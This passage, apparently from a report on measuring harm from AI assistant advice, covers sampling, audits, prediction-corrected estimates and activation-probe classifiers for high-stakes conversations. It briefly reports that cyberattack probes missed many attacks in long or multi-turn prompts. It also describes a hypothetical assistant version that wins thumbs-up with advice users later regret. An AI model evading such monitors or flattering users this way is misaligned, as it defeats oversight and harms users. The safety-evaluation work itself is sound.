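Active testing failed in one case, when Berrada and colleagues used the larger surrogate on film reviews. They found that 75% of the 45 reviews on which the tested model had seemed most wrong were mislabeled. Once they removed the suspicious reviews, the method worked again. Wrong answers can cause similar errors in a follow-up study. If the company splits its budget 247 to 1,753 and one ordinary user wrongly reports a serious harm, the estimate rises by 559 harms.

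In practice a tester runs the method only once, so they can't see how much the estimate would vary from run to run. Berrada and colleagues propose estimating this variation by repeatedly resampling the weighted results. Their approximate 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the true value 88% of the time, so they are useful but somewhat too narrow.

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same weights to models that write free-form answers, and the method did not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. A surrogate was sometimes confident about a question that the tested model got wrong. Such questions were unlikely to be sampled, so they received a very large weight when they were. A better measure of the surrogate's uncertainty didn't help.

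They had more success with five strata based on how much the surrogate's answers to a question differed in meaning. They sampled the uncertain strata more heavily, but their formula limits the highest sampling rate to about 1.7 times the lowest. With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with random sampling. This method also sets every interaction's chance of selection before any follow-up answers come in.

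For most systems in one test, adapting the selection did not beat a simple fixed method. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on data that already had all the human judgements, including answers from 19 question-answering systems to the same 1,000 questions. The fixed method sorted each system's answers into ten strata by an automatic score and sampled every stratum in proportion to its size. An adaptive method that used a pilot to decide where to sample beat random sampling after the same pilot for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the fixed method for only four.

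A more cautious adaptive method did better. It started with a split based on the scores and used the pilot to make only small adjustments. This lowered the squared error for 17 of the 19 systems, compared with using the scores alone. But when the researchers pooled the pilot with the later answers, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. The same adjustment helped in just one of eight set-ups on data about which of two answers people prefer.

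They advise starting with the baseline and adapting only if there is evidence that adapting helps. Proportional sampling would barely help the invented company, because serious harm is rare in both of its strata. But the company can follow the rest of the advice by using the classifier's scores to set unequal chances of selection and changing them only when the results justify it.

### A predictor that improves while the estimate stays unbiased

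The case for adapting is stronger when a predictor starts out poor and improves quickly. *Active Measurement* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a scientist who wants to count the birds in a large photograph. The scientist divides the photograph into tiles, and a computer-vision model predicts how many birds each tile contains. The method draws a tile at random, with probability proportional to its predicted count. The scientist counts the birds in that tile, and the model learns from the count before the next draw.

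Each draw gives a new estimate of the total number of birds. To get it, the scientist divides the new tile's count by that tile's chance of being drawn, then adds the birds counted in earlier tiles. Suppose the scientist has counted 3,000 birds so far, and the next tile had a 1% chance of being drawn and contains 90. The estimate is 3,000 + 90/0.01 = 12,000. The model's predictions affect only the chances, so they can't bias the estimate.

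The final figure is a weighted average of all these estimates. Later ones deserve more weight because the model has improved and fewer tiles remain uncounted. Hamilton and colleagues give the estimate from draw *t*, out of *N* tiles, a weight proportional to

√t / ((N − t)(N − t + 1))

The square root accounts for the improving model, and the rest of the formula accounts for the shrinking pool. If the model's rate of improvement is within the assumed range, the variance is at most 9/8 of the lowest that any weights could achieve. After the scientist had counted 50 tiles of a photograph of a flock of tree swallows in Connecticut, the method estimated 11,977 birds, plus or minus 1,076. The true number was 12,486.

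These weights depend only on the order of the draws, not on the results. Giving the most weight to the estimates that look most precise can bring the bias back. Suppose the invented company pools its months that way, with its budget split 247 to 1,753. A month in which it happens to find no harm after ordinary conversations would look more precise than it is and count about nine times as much as a month with two such harms, so the pooled estimate would be far too low. Weighting all months equally avoids this.

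Active measurement applies only partly to follow-ups. The birds in a photograph stay the same while the scientist counts them, so every tile adds to what is known about one fixed total. April's conversations are different from January's. The company can keep the improved predictor, but it can't determine April's total with certainty from January's harms, so it has to estimate that total from April's follow-ups.

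### Tax audits

Tax authorities are in a position much closer to an AI company's, because their results arrive late and they receive new returns each year. Henderson and colleagues tested whether the United States Internal Revenue Service could replace its separate research and operational audits with one sample that serves both purposes.

The researchers used the agency's research audits from 2006 to 2014 and treated them as the whole population, so they knew the true average underpayment. Each method could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. The audit results arrived a year late, so the choice for 2008 could use only the results from 2006. Every method therefore chose at random for the first two years. They ran each method 20 times, each time on a different random 80% of the returns.

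The method they propose, *adaptive bin sampling*, repeats these steps each year:

1. A model that has learned from past audits predicts how much each taxpayer has underpaid.
2. The method can take a few returns with the highest predictions for certain.
3. It converts the other predictions into scores with an adjustable formula. One setting makes all the scores nearly equal, and the other extreme concentrates them on the riskiest returns.
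4. It sorts the returns into bins with similar scores and gives each bin a chance proportional to its average score. The agency can also set a minimum chance for every bin.
5. For each audit, it draws a bin by these chances and then a random return from that bin.
6. When the results arrive, it weights each one by one over its inclusion probability to estimate the average for all taxpayers. The model then learns from the new audits.

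The table uses invented figures to show the effect of steps 4 and 5, with 10,200 returns in three bins and 600 audits.

| Bin | Returns | Chance at each draw | Audits, on average | Weight of each audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8,000 | 10% | 60 | 133 |
| Medium risk | 1,500 | 30% | 180 | 8.3 |
| High risk | 700 | 60% | 360 | 1.9 |

Most of the audits go to the high-risk bin, but a low-risk return still has a 60 in 8,000 chance of being audited. Each year's estimate is unbiased because the bins and their audit chances are fixed before the draw, and the estimate uses only that year's audits.

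Henderson and colleagues compared this with a greedy method, which audits the 600 returns with the highest predictions and uses the model to estimate the average for everyone. They also tried a mixed method, which chose most returns greedily and a small share at random.

| Method | Underpayment found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits finding less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
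| Greedy | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive bins, set to find the most | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, set for less spread | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Mixed, estimate from the model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Mixed, estimate from the random share only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

(The spread is the standard deviation of the estimate's percentage error over the 20 runs.)

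Adaptive bins found more than three times as much underpayment as random audits and nearly as much as the greedy method. The confidence intervals for all the targeted methods overlap, so the $2.1 million difference between greedy and adaptive bins may be due to chance. The targeted methods also put fewer people through audits that found almost nothing.

The measured bias of 0.4% is weak evidence that the method is unbiased, because with a spread of 31% and only 20 runs, it could easily have been 7% by luck. The mathematical proof is better evidence. But the greedy method's bias of 16.4% is far too large to be luck.

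*Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation* (Chugg, Henderson and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the greedy method's bias. When a model predicts the results of unaudited returns, the bias is the sum of the model's errors, each multiplied by the chance that the return is not audited. Under greedy selection, that chance is 100% for every return outside the top 600. After the first two years, the model is also trained mostly on risky returns, so it may well predict the others badly, and those errors would go undetected. An AI company would have the same problem if it called only users with high scores and used a model to predict the other users' answers.

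The unbiased adaptive-bin estimate had a larger total error than the greedy one, though. Counting both bias and spread, it was typically off by about 31%, or 25% with the more cautious setting, compared with about 19% for the greedy estimate. The mixed method with a model-based estimate was the most accurate, at about 10%, even better than random sampling. It would be a reasonable choice for a single year's estimate, but averaging over several years tends to cancel an unbiased method's errors and may not remove a model's bias. The agency also treats unbiasedness as a policy priority. Federal guidelines from 2018 called for statistically valid estimates of improper payments with a margin of error of 3% or better, which no method here could approach with 600 audits a year.

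Chugg and colleagues later replaced the bins with a smoother rule. Each return's chance of selection rises exponentially with its predicted underpayment, and a single setting controls how steeply. On four datasets, this rule gave a better trade-off between the money found and the precision of the estimate than adaptive bins did, and the estimate was nearly unbiased. The small bias arises because their fast method of drawing a batch only approximates the intended chances.

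### From tax returns to conversations

An AI company could adopt much of this design. It could replace its two strata with several bins, revise the bins after each month's results, and draw one sample both to find harmed users and to estimate harm. It would need to record each month's selection chances and keep a minimum chance for every bin. The minimum matters more when the selection adapts, because if the predictor wrongly marked a topic as safe, the company would otherwise stop the follow-ups that could correct the error.

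The company would learn far more slowly than the tax agency. Almost half of the random audits found at least $200 of underpayment, whereas serious harm follows only one conversation in 500. With 247 flagged and 1,753 ordinary follow-ups a month, the company would have about 170 examples of serious harm after a year. Those examples may be enough to show that housing questions are riskier than others, but probably not to train a detailed predictor. Recording milder harms, such as wasted money or a missed deadline, would give the company more data.

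Taxpayers also can't refuse an audit, but users can ignore a call. The company chooses whom to call, but it only partly knows the chance of getting an answer from a given user. Adapting could make this problem worse. If people harmed by housing advice rarely pick up the phone, the early results would make housing advice look safe, and the company would then call even fewer of them.

Finally, the company may replace its assistant before the first results arrive. January's follow-ups concern the version running in January, and by April a new one may give different advice and attract different questions. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) studies a related problem, in which an auditor has records of an old system and wants to know how a new one will perform. The auditor runs extra trials in rounds to cover "audit blind spots", which are situations that the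 new system often reaches but the records rarely cover. In simulations and on driving data from Waymo, adding these trials gave more accurate estimates than using the old records alone.

An auditor can place a driving system in a chosen situation, but a company has to wait for users to bring their problems. It can still apply the same principle when a new version comes out, by moving its selection chances back towards the original split for a few months and giving extra follow-ups to kinds of conversation that were rare under the old version. If the company only wants to count harms, it loses little precision this way, because a wide range of splits is nearly as precise as the best one.

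## Can cheap predictions of the outcome stretch the budget?

After 2,000 follow-ups, the company has only transcripts for the other 998,000 conversations. A language model could read those transcripts and predict what each follow-up would find. If the company uses its real follow-ups to correct the predictions, its estimates stay unbiased and often become more precise. The gain in precision can be large for common outcomes. For serious harm, which follows one conversation in 500, the predictions are more useful for deciding whom to call.

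### Why the average prediction is biased

Suppose the model labels every conversation "harm" or "no harm", catches 80% of the conversations followed by serious harm, and wrongly labels 1% of the others as harmful. It would find 1,584 of the 1,980 real harms and add about 9,980 false ones, so the company would report nearly six times the true number. Reading more transcripts wouldn't help, because the model would make the same kinds of mistakes on them.

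A highly accurate model can still badly misestimate the rate of serious harm. This model labels 99% of conversations correctly, but always answering "no harm" would be correct 99.8% of the time and give an estimate of zero harms. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a share *r* of yes-or-no labels are right, their average can still be off by as much as 1 − *r*. At 99% accuracy, that is one percentage point, or five times the true rate of serious harm.

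Uncorrected labels can also make a result look more certain than it is. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a study that treated 90% accurate labels as if they were all correct. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### Correcting the predictions

Let *f* be the predicted outcome of a conversation, *y* its real outcome and π its inclusion probability. The corrected estimate of the total is

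Σ f (over all conversations) + Σ (y − f)/π (over those followed up)

The second sum uses the usual weights to estimate the model's total error. Its average over all possible draws is Σy − Σf, so adding the first sum, Σf, cancels the predictions and leaves the true total, Σy. Dividing the estimated total by 1,000,000 gives the estimated average outcome, which is the mean prediction plus the weighted mean error.

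For example, a model might put the chance of serious harm at 10% for every flagged conversation and 0.1% for every ordinary one. Its predictions add up to 2,000 harms in flagged conversations and 980 in ordinary ones, for a total of 2,980. The company then follows up 247 flagged conversations and finds 12 harms, compared with a predicted 24.7. It finds 2 harms in 1,753 ordinary conversations, compared with a predicted 1.75. Multiplying these errors by weights of 81 and 559 gives about −1,028 and +138, and adding both to 2,980 gives a corrected estimate of 2,090.

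The same follow-ups gave the same estimate earlier, without any predictions. The model predicted the same chance of harm for every conversation in a stratum, so it added no information beyond the strata. Predictions make a stratified estimate more precise only if they distinguish between conversations in the same stratum.

Survey statisticians call this formula the difference estimator. To estimate a country's wheat harvest, for instance, they could add up last year's figures for all farms, then add the average change in a sample of farms multiplied by the total number of farms. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that their estimator of an average is the difference estimator. They extend the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and prove that the confidence intervals are valid however the machine-learning model makes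 its predictions.

Egami and colleagues' method, *design-based supervised learning*, applies the same correction when some documents are more likely than others to get an expert label. With this method, a company can also train the predictor on its own follow-ups. It could split its conversations into five groups and predict the outcomes in each group with a model trained only on the other four. If it checked the model on the follow-ups used to train it, the errors would look too small, and the correction would be too small as a result.

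In *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, Duan and Pelger tested whether the tone of news about a company predicts its share returns the next month, using language models to rate about 260,000 headlines. The ratings alone gave estimated effects from 0.083 to 0.226 across twelve combinations of model and prompt. Human labels for 5% of the data gave an estimate of 0.561 on their own, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 1.15. Combining them with the models' ratings gave 0.312, with an interval half as wide (0.01 to 0.61). All twelve uncorrected estimates were below this combined estimate, although the models agreed with the human labels 75–86% of the time.

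### How much precision the predictions add

A correction can also make an estimate less precise. If the company used the model with 9,980 false alarms to correct an estimate from 2,000 random follow-ups, the variance would be about five times as high as with no predictions. Each false alarm in the sample shifts the estimate, and the number of false alarms varies far more than the number of harms.

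To prevent this, the company can multiply all the predictions by a number λ before using them in the formula. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. For random follow-ups, the best λ is very nearly the covariance between predictions and outcomes, divided by the variance of the predictions. In the example it is about 0.14, which is roughly the share of the model's "harm" labels that are right. The company should estimate λ from earlier months, because one month's random follow-ups would contain only about four harms.

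If there are far more predictions than follow-ups, the best λ reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. A correlation of 0.5 gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so 2,000 random follow-ups with predictions are as precise as 2,000/0.75, or about 2,667, without them.

| Correlation between prediction and outcome | What 2,000 random follow-ups are worth |
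|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,020 |
| 0.3 | 2,198 |
| 0.5 | 2,667 |
| 0.7 | 3,922 |
| 0.9 | 10,526 |

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit for language models that judge other models' answers as right or wrong. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare. A similar limit may apply if a company uses the assistant's own model to predict outcomes, since a model that could predict its advice would turn out badly might not have given it.

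Predictions also cost money, but the company doesn't need one for every conversation. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of predicted cases to check:

√(k × e/(v − e))

Here *k* is the price of a prediction divided by the price of a check, *e* is the average squared error of the predictions, and *v* is the variance of the outcome. If an interview costs £9, and a well-scaled prediction costs 5p and has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, the company should follow up about 13% of the conversations for which it buys a prediction. It could spend £740 of its £18,000 on 14,900 predictions and the rest on 1,920 interviews. The resulting estimate would be as precise as one from about 2,450 interviews without predictions.

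In one of their tests, the researchers estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat those of Claude 2.1. The expensive rating was the majority verdict from ten runs of a language model, and the cheap one came from a smaller model trained to predict such verdicts. By combining the two, they reached a typical error of five percentage points for about 40% of the usual budget. A company can't expect to save as much on follow-ups, because a model that reads the bookkeeper's transcript has to predict events that haven't happened yet.

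### Why rare outcomes gain less

The model that catches 80% of serious harms has a correlation of only 0.33 with serious harm, because its false alarms outnumber the harms it catches by six to one. With its predictions, 2,000 random follow-ups would be worth about 2,240 without them. If the model had the same error rates but predicted a milder outcome that follows 20% of conversations, such as a wasted afternoon, the correlation would be 0.85 and the same 2,000 follow-ups would be worth about 7,000.

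Without scaling, the requirement is even stricter. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues show that a cheap rater doesn't help with random follow-ups if its average squared error exceeds the variance of the outcome. For yes-or-no labels, the average squared error is the share of wrong labels, and the variance of serious harm is about 0.2%. A model would therefore have to mislabel fewer than one conversation in 500. Even labeling every conversation "no harm" just misses that standard.

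The company gains much more if it uses the labels to choose its follow-ups. It could treat the 11,560 conversations labelled "harm" as one stratum and all the others as a second. Using Neyman's formula, it would follow up 335 conversations from the first and 1,665 from the second, for a standard error of about 530 harms. If the company called users at random and used the labels only to correct the estimate, the standard error would be about 940, compared with 990 for the plain lottery.

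### Sampling where the prediction is likely to be wrong

Once the predictions are part of the estimate, the company should choose follow-ups by how wrong each prediction is likely to be. If it decides on each conversation by a separate random draw, the variance of the estimated total is

Σ (y − f)² × (1/π − 1)

A small increase in a conversation's inclusion probability π lowers the variance by an amount proportional to (y − f)²/π². As with Neyman's formula, the company should shift its budget until this reduction is the same for every conversation, which makes π proportional to the size of the prediction error, |y − f|. The company can't know this error before the follow-up, so it uses the square root of the expected squared error instead.

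The conversations with the largest expected errors need not have the highest stakes. A company that wants to help people would first call a user who describes sending his life savings to a scammer, for whom a model may predict a 99% chance of serious harm. When such a probability *p* is accurate, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). Its square root is about 0.1 when *p* is 99% and 0.5 when *p* is 50%. The rule would therefore make a conversation with a 50% chance of harm about five times as likely to get a follow-up as the scam victim's, and a conversation with a 1% chance of harm just as likely as his.

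In the invented example, the two orders mostly agree because few conversations have more than an even chance of ending in serious harm, and below an even chance, uncertainty rises with risk. The rule is then close to the square-root rule for counting harms.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, derived the rule and tested the approach on a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election. They wanted to estimate how many people approved of Joe Biden's post-election messaging. They trained a model on half of the data to predict approval from facts such as age, education and political affiliation. In the other half, they sampled more answers where the model was unsure and corrected the estimate as above.

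The method needed over 85% fewer answers than plain random sampling to get an equally narrow interval, but only about 25% fewer than random sampling with the same predictions and correction. The predictions and correction would therefore have reduced the number of answers needed by about 80% even with random sampling. Approval of a politician is common and probably easy to predict from someone's party, so most of the gain came from the correction. When harm is rare, most of the gain comes from selecting which cases to follow up.

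For yes-or-no answers, Zrnic and Candès sampled in proportion to the chance that the model's best guess was wrong, rather than the square root of that chance. That worked in the survey, but for harm as rare as in the example, it has the same fault as the selection rule in active testing and does no better than the lottery. They also advise mixing the rule with uniform sampling. An equal mix would lower the standard error from about 990 harms to about 830, close to the 790 of the best split.

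Mixing also helps when a model's uncertainty estimates are wrong. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, trained a model on only a small part of the Pew data, and sampling by its uncertainty then did worse than sampling at random. They propose estimating the model's errors and choosing the mix with the lowest worst-case variance, allowing for mistakes in those estimates. On the survey, this did better than either rule alone. A company could also have several models predict each outcome and follow up more often where the predictions differ more, which is the signal Duan and Pelger used.

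### Relying on the predictor alone

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, leave out the correction. They use the checked cases only to train a predictor, then average its predictions over all cases. Because this estimate needs no weights, the tester can always pick the most informative case and doesn't have to record each case's chance of being picked. A false report of harm also distorts the estimate less, because the predictor can treat it as noise and no large weight can magnify it. In tests on image classifiers, the method was more accurate than weighted methods with the same number of labels.

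The researchers acknowledge that the method's theoretical guarantees are weaker. The estimate is right only if the predictor is right, on average, about the unchecked cases. If the company's predictor put the rate of serious harm after ordinary conversations at 0.05% when the true rate was 0.1%, the estimate would be 490 harms too low. As with clipped weights, that error may be acceptable for a single month, but pooling more months wouldn't make it smaller.

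### Early signals in place of later outcomes

Some outcomes take months to appear, and a company may want to compare two versions of its assistant before then. It could use signals that arrive within days, such as a thumbs-up, a stated plan to follow the advice or a return visit. The economist Susan Athey and her colleagues combine several early signals into one prediction of the long-term outcome, which they call a surrogate index. A company would build and use one in three steps:

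1. It takes older conversations for which it has both the early signals and the later outcomes, and learns to predict the outcomes from the signals.
2. It randomly assigns users to one of the two versions and records their early signals.
3. It predicts each user's long-term outcome and compares the averages for the two versions.

This works if the version affects the long-term outcome only through the early signals, so that two users with the same signals have the same prospects whichever version they used. The signals must also predict outcomes the same way they did in the older data.

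Pinterest relies on a similar assumption, although its surrogate replaces an expensive label rather than a later outcome. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site estimates what share of views goes to certain kinds of content in about 100 experiments a day. Having a language model label a new sample for every experiment would cost too much, so Pinterest groups items by a cheap model's score and uses one shared labelled sample to find what fraction of each group belongs to the category. It then applies those fractions to the views in each experiment. In about 300 checks, the surrogate's 95% interval contained the figure from direct labelling 92% of the time.

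The surrogate was less accurate in an experiment that removed high-scoring items in two categories. Direct labelling showed drops of 19% and 24%, while the surrogate showed drops of 27% and 36%. Chance may explain part of the gap. But the surrogate works only if a score means the same thing in every experiment, and removing items based on their scores may have weakened the link between score and content.

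A thumbs-up could similarly stop predicting good outcomes if a new version of an assistant pleases users with advice they later regret. Conversations with a higher potential for distortion already get more thumbs-up than average. These invented figures show how a surrogate based on thumbs-up ratings could then point in the wrong direction.

| | Users who give a thumbs-up | Later regret after a thumbs-up | Later regret after a thumbs-down | Regret overall |
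|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| New version, as predicted | 90% | 10% | 40% | 13% |
| New version, in reality | 90% | 18% | 40% | 20% |

The surrogate predicts that regret will fall by three points, but regret actually rises by four. More thumbs-up data would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. If the company instead followed up 1,000 randomly chosen users of each version, the estimated difference in regret would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, small enough to rule out the predicted fall.

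The company needs follow-ups on both versions, because a correction based on the old one may not work for the new one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same problem with language models that grade answers. A grader's error rates can differ between the two models being compared, so the difference between their scores is less reliable than either score alone.

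## Can a learned classifier be trusted to say which interactions matter?

A company can use a stakes classifier to decide how often to follow up on each kind of conversation, but shouldn't rely on it to decide which conversations to ignore. In tests, a typical classifier at strict settings misses about half of the high-stakes conversations, and a company using one can't tell which conversations it has missed. As long as every conversation keeps a known chance of a follow-up, these misses make the company's estimates less precise but don't bias them.

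### Building a classifier from synthetic conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, show how to build a cheap stakes classifier. They call an interaction high-stakes if the text indicates that the model's answer or action could have serious consequences in the real world. They trained their classifier on about 8,000 short texts, which they made with OpenAI's model GPT-4o:

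1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations on the same topic, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In one pair, a teacher finds that a chemical plant is dumping waste in the sea, and another teacher tries to revive interest in the school compost bin.
2. For each situation, GPT-4o wrote a message that someone might send, varying the tone, length, style and language.
3. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. The researchers discarded messages with a rating from 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8.
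4. They also removed messages dominated by words that gave the answer away, such as "minor" or "trivial".

The classifier is a *probe*, a very small model that reads the internal activations of a larger one. When a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, called activations. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, which gives 8,192 numbers per token. Their main probe has two lists of learned weights, *v* and *q*. Multiplying a token's activations by *v* shows how strongly the token suggests high stakes, and multiplying them by *q* shows how much the token should count. The score for the whole conversation is

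σ(Σ wₛ(v·aₛ)), where wₛ = exp(q·aₛ) / Σ exp(q·aₜ)

Here aₛ stands for the activations of token *s*, the weights wₛ add up to 1, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. In one example, the word "jammer" suggested high stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and rated the text low-stakes.

The probe takes little computation because the assistant has already produced the activations while answering the user. It needs about 16,000 calculations per token, about a millionth of the 16 billion needed by a separate language model with 8 billion parameters. It would save the invented company the £50,000 cost of grading a whole month's conversations with a large model. But a company can use the probe only if it can read its model's activations, and a company renting a model from another developer probably can't.

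### How many high-stakes conversations it catches

McKenzie and colleagues tested the probe on six existing datasets, again with labels from GPT-4o. The probe scored a random high-stakes text above a random low-stakes one about 92% of the time. Medium-sized language models did about as well. But at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes texts, the probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model caught 55%.

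Both would probably do worse on real traffic. The researchers made half of the texts in the test sets high-stakes and left out ambiguous cases, which might well have included the bookkeeper's question about resigning. Some of the datasets contain only medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, or social media posts, with no chats with an assistant.

The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test texts, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's particular standard for high stakes. The researchers checked about 20 texts from each dataset by hand. They agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 87% of them, but with one another on only 78%.

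Suppose that 20,000 of the month's 1,000,000 conversations are high-stakes, and that the probe does as well as it did in the tests. It would catch 8,600 of them and miss 11,400. It would also raise 9,800 false alarms by flagging 1% of the other 980,000. Only 47% of the flagged conversations would be high-stakes, compared with 98% in a balanced test. The best language model would catch 11,000 with the same number of false alarms.

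The invented example has so far assumed that serious harm follows 5% of flagged conversations and 0.1% of the others. If the 5% rate instead applies to conversations that are truly high-stakes, and the 0.1% rate to those that aren't, the probe's mistakes bring the rates for flagged and unflagged conversations closer together. Harm would follow 2.4% of the conversations it flags and 0.16% of the rest. A company that followed up on 2,000 flagged conversations would find about 48 harmed users, compared with 100 if the flags were perfect.

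Stratification would also lose most of its benefit for estimating the number of harms. With the best split of 2,000 follow-ups, the standard error would be about 930 harms, compared with 790 for perfect flags and 990 for the lottery. The best language model would lower it only to about 910. The company could probably reduce the error further by sorting the scores into several strata, because many missed conversations may have scored just below the strict threshold.

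Before a company uses the probe's scores in Neyman's formula or the square-root rule, it should also measure how often harm follows conversations in each range of scores. The scores were mostly lower than GPT-4o's labels warranted, and even an accurate stakes score wouldn't give the probability of harm, since a high-stakes question may get an excellent answer.

Some of the probe's errors are easy to understand. It rated a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Jokes sometimes lowered the scores of serious requests, as did placing a harmless request about a trip to Barcelona before a harmful one. The probe might similarly overlook a user who mentions a visa deadline at the end of a long chat about holiday plans.

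### Newer classifiers

Google DeepMind has since used probes with its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe can fail badly on texts unlike its training data. One probe with a design similar to McKenzie and colleagues' missed 10% of short attack requests, but 88% of those in very long prompts, which its training data didn't include. It also missed 36% of attacks that emerged over several turns of a conversation, though it had trained on some. A redesigned probe that takes the highest average score in any short stretch of text missed only 3% of the requests in long prompts, but still missed 26% of the attacks spread over several turns.

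Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model, which read only the prompts that the probe could not classify confidently. With the language model reading about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. For the invented company, reading 8% of conversations instead of all of them would cut the monthly cost from £50,000 to £4,000. The company should set its thresholds differently from Kramár and colleagues, who counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. When a company is choosing follow-ups, a false alarm does much less damage, since at worst it leads to an unnecessary call.

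Better probe designs haven't helped much with detecting high-stakes text in general. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) developed a probe that requires evidence from several parts of a text, so that one alarming word isn't enough (*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*). It was much better than earlier probes at detecting requests about biological weapons. But on McKenzie and colleagues' six datasets, it improved the overall ranking of texts by less than 0.3 percentage points, and at low false-alarm rates it was no better than the best older probes. He, Sel and colleagues think the gain was small partly because "high-stakes" has a broad, loose definition that no experts have validated.

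A classifier can also do well at a related task without identifying which interactions need follow-up. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the AI company Reflection that helps staff choose which logged conversations to review. When set to flag no more than 5% of safe requests, it catches 78.6% of harmful ones. But it scores 14 kinds of policy violation, so it isn't designed to pick out a question about resigning or a filing deadline, which violates no policy. It is also intended only for English.

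Ovalle and colleagues' comparison with other models is still useful to a company that samples by score. At the default settings, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, was almost as accurate on requests as their model, but it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests under the 5% limit. Reasoning models like this one tend to produce scores close to 0 or 1, so they can't rank the cases in between. To set different chances of follow-up, a company needs scores that separate moderately risky conversations from very risky ones.

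### What counts as high stakes?

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, provide a real figure to compare with the invented 2%. They used a language model to label 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. About a third contained no task that the model could assess. It rated 12% of the rest as high-stakes, or about 8% of all the conversations. If 8% of the invented company's traffic were high-stakes, 79% of the probe's flags would be correct instead of 47%.

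However, the share depends on the definition. Shao and colleagues' rubric covers how reversible a task is, how much damage a mistake could do, and whether people other than the user will see the result. Legal and financial guidance ranked highest of nine subjects by this standard, and personal health and lifestyle guidance ranked second-lowest. The bookkeeper's private decision might also get a low rating. Sharma and colleagues list workplace decisions as medium-stakes, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's rubric lists career moves as highly consequential. A company has to decide how to rate such cases before it trains a classifier, because the classifier will reproduce the judgments in its labels.

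The labels also need checking. Shao and colleagues compared the language model's labels with their own on ten conversations for each rubric, and at first only 56% matched. They revised the instructions until all ten matched. Because they used the same conversations to revise the instructions, this is weaker evidence than ten correct labels on new conversations, which would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

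The choice of test conversations can considerably change a classifier's measured agreement with people. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two human annotators agreed with a language model's labels on 52% and 39% of a sample stratified by label. After weighting the sample to match the real mix of conversations, the researchers estimated agreement at 72% and 81%. A company should therefore sample test conversations from its own traffic with known probabilities, and weight the results as it would those from follow-ups.

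### Severe cases that the classifier misses

A high-stakes conversation that the classifier misses stays in the ordinary stratum, where each follow-up has a weight of 1,179 under the severity split (1,169 flagged and 831 ordinary follow-ups). Suppose an interviewer reaches someone who lost a residence permit after a routine-looking question, and the company scores the severity at 10. This one call adds about 11,800 units to the estimate, more than the month's true total of 10,980.

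If the classifier missed 20 such cases a month, the company would follow up on one of them in about one month out of sixty. Its estimate for that month would be roughly double the true total, and its estimates for the other months would be slightly too low on average. These errors cancel out over time, so the estimate is unbiased, but its standard error rises from 15% to about 20% of the true total.

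The company should keep the unusual call in the estimate, even if it looks like an outlier. If it always discarded such calls, severe harms after ordinary conversations would never count, and the estimate would be too low on average. It should state how much of the total comes from that one call and pool several months of data before drawing conclusions. A probability floor also limits how large the weights can get.

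A second classifier could reduce the problem before the company draws its sample. Suppose a language model flags 49,000 ordinary conversations as doubtful, and the company takes 200 of its 831 ordinary follow-ups from these. Each would have a weight of 245. A severe case among them would add about 2,450 units instead of 11,800, and the company would be nearly five times as likely to find it.

### When people start using the assistant differently

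A classifier can become less accurate when people bring new problems to the assistant or describe old ones differently. As Pinterest's simulation of worsening scores showed, this makes a weighted estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

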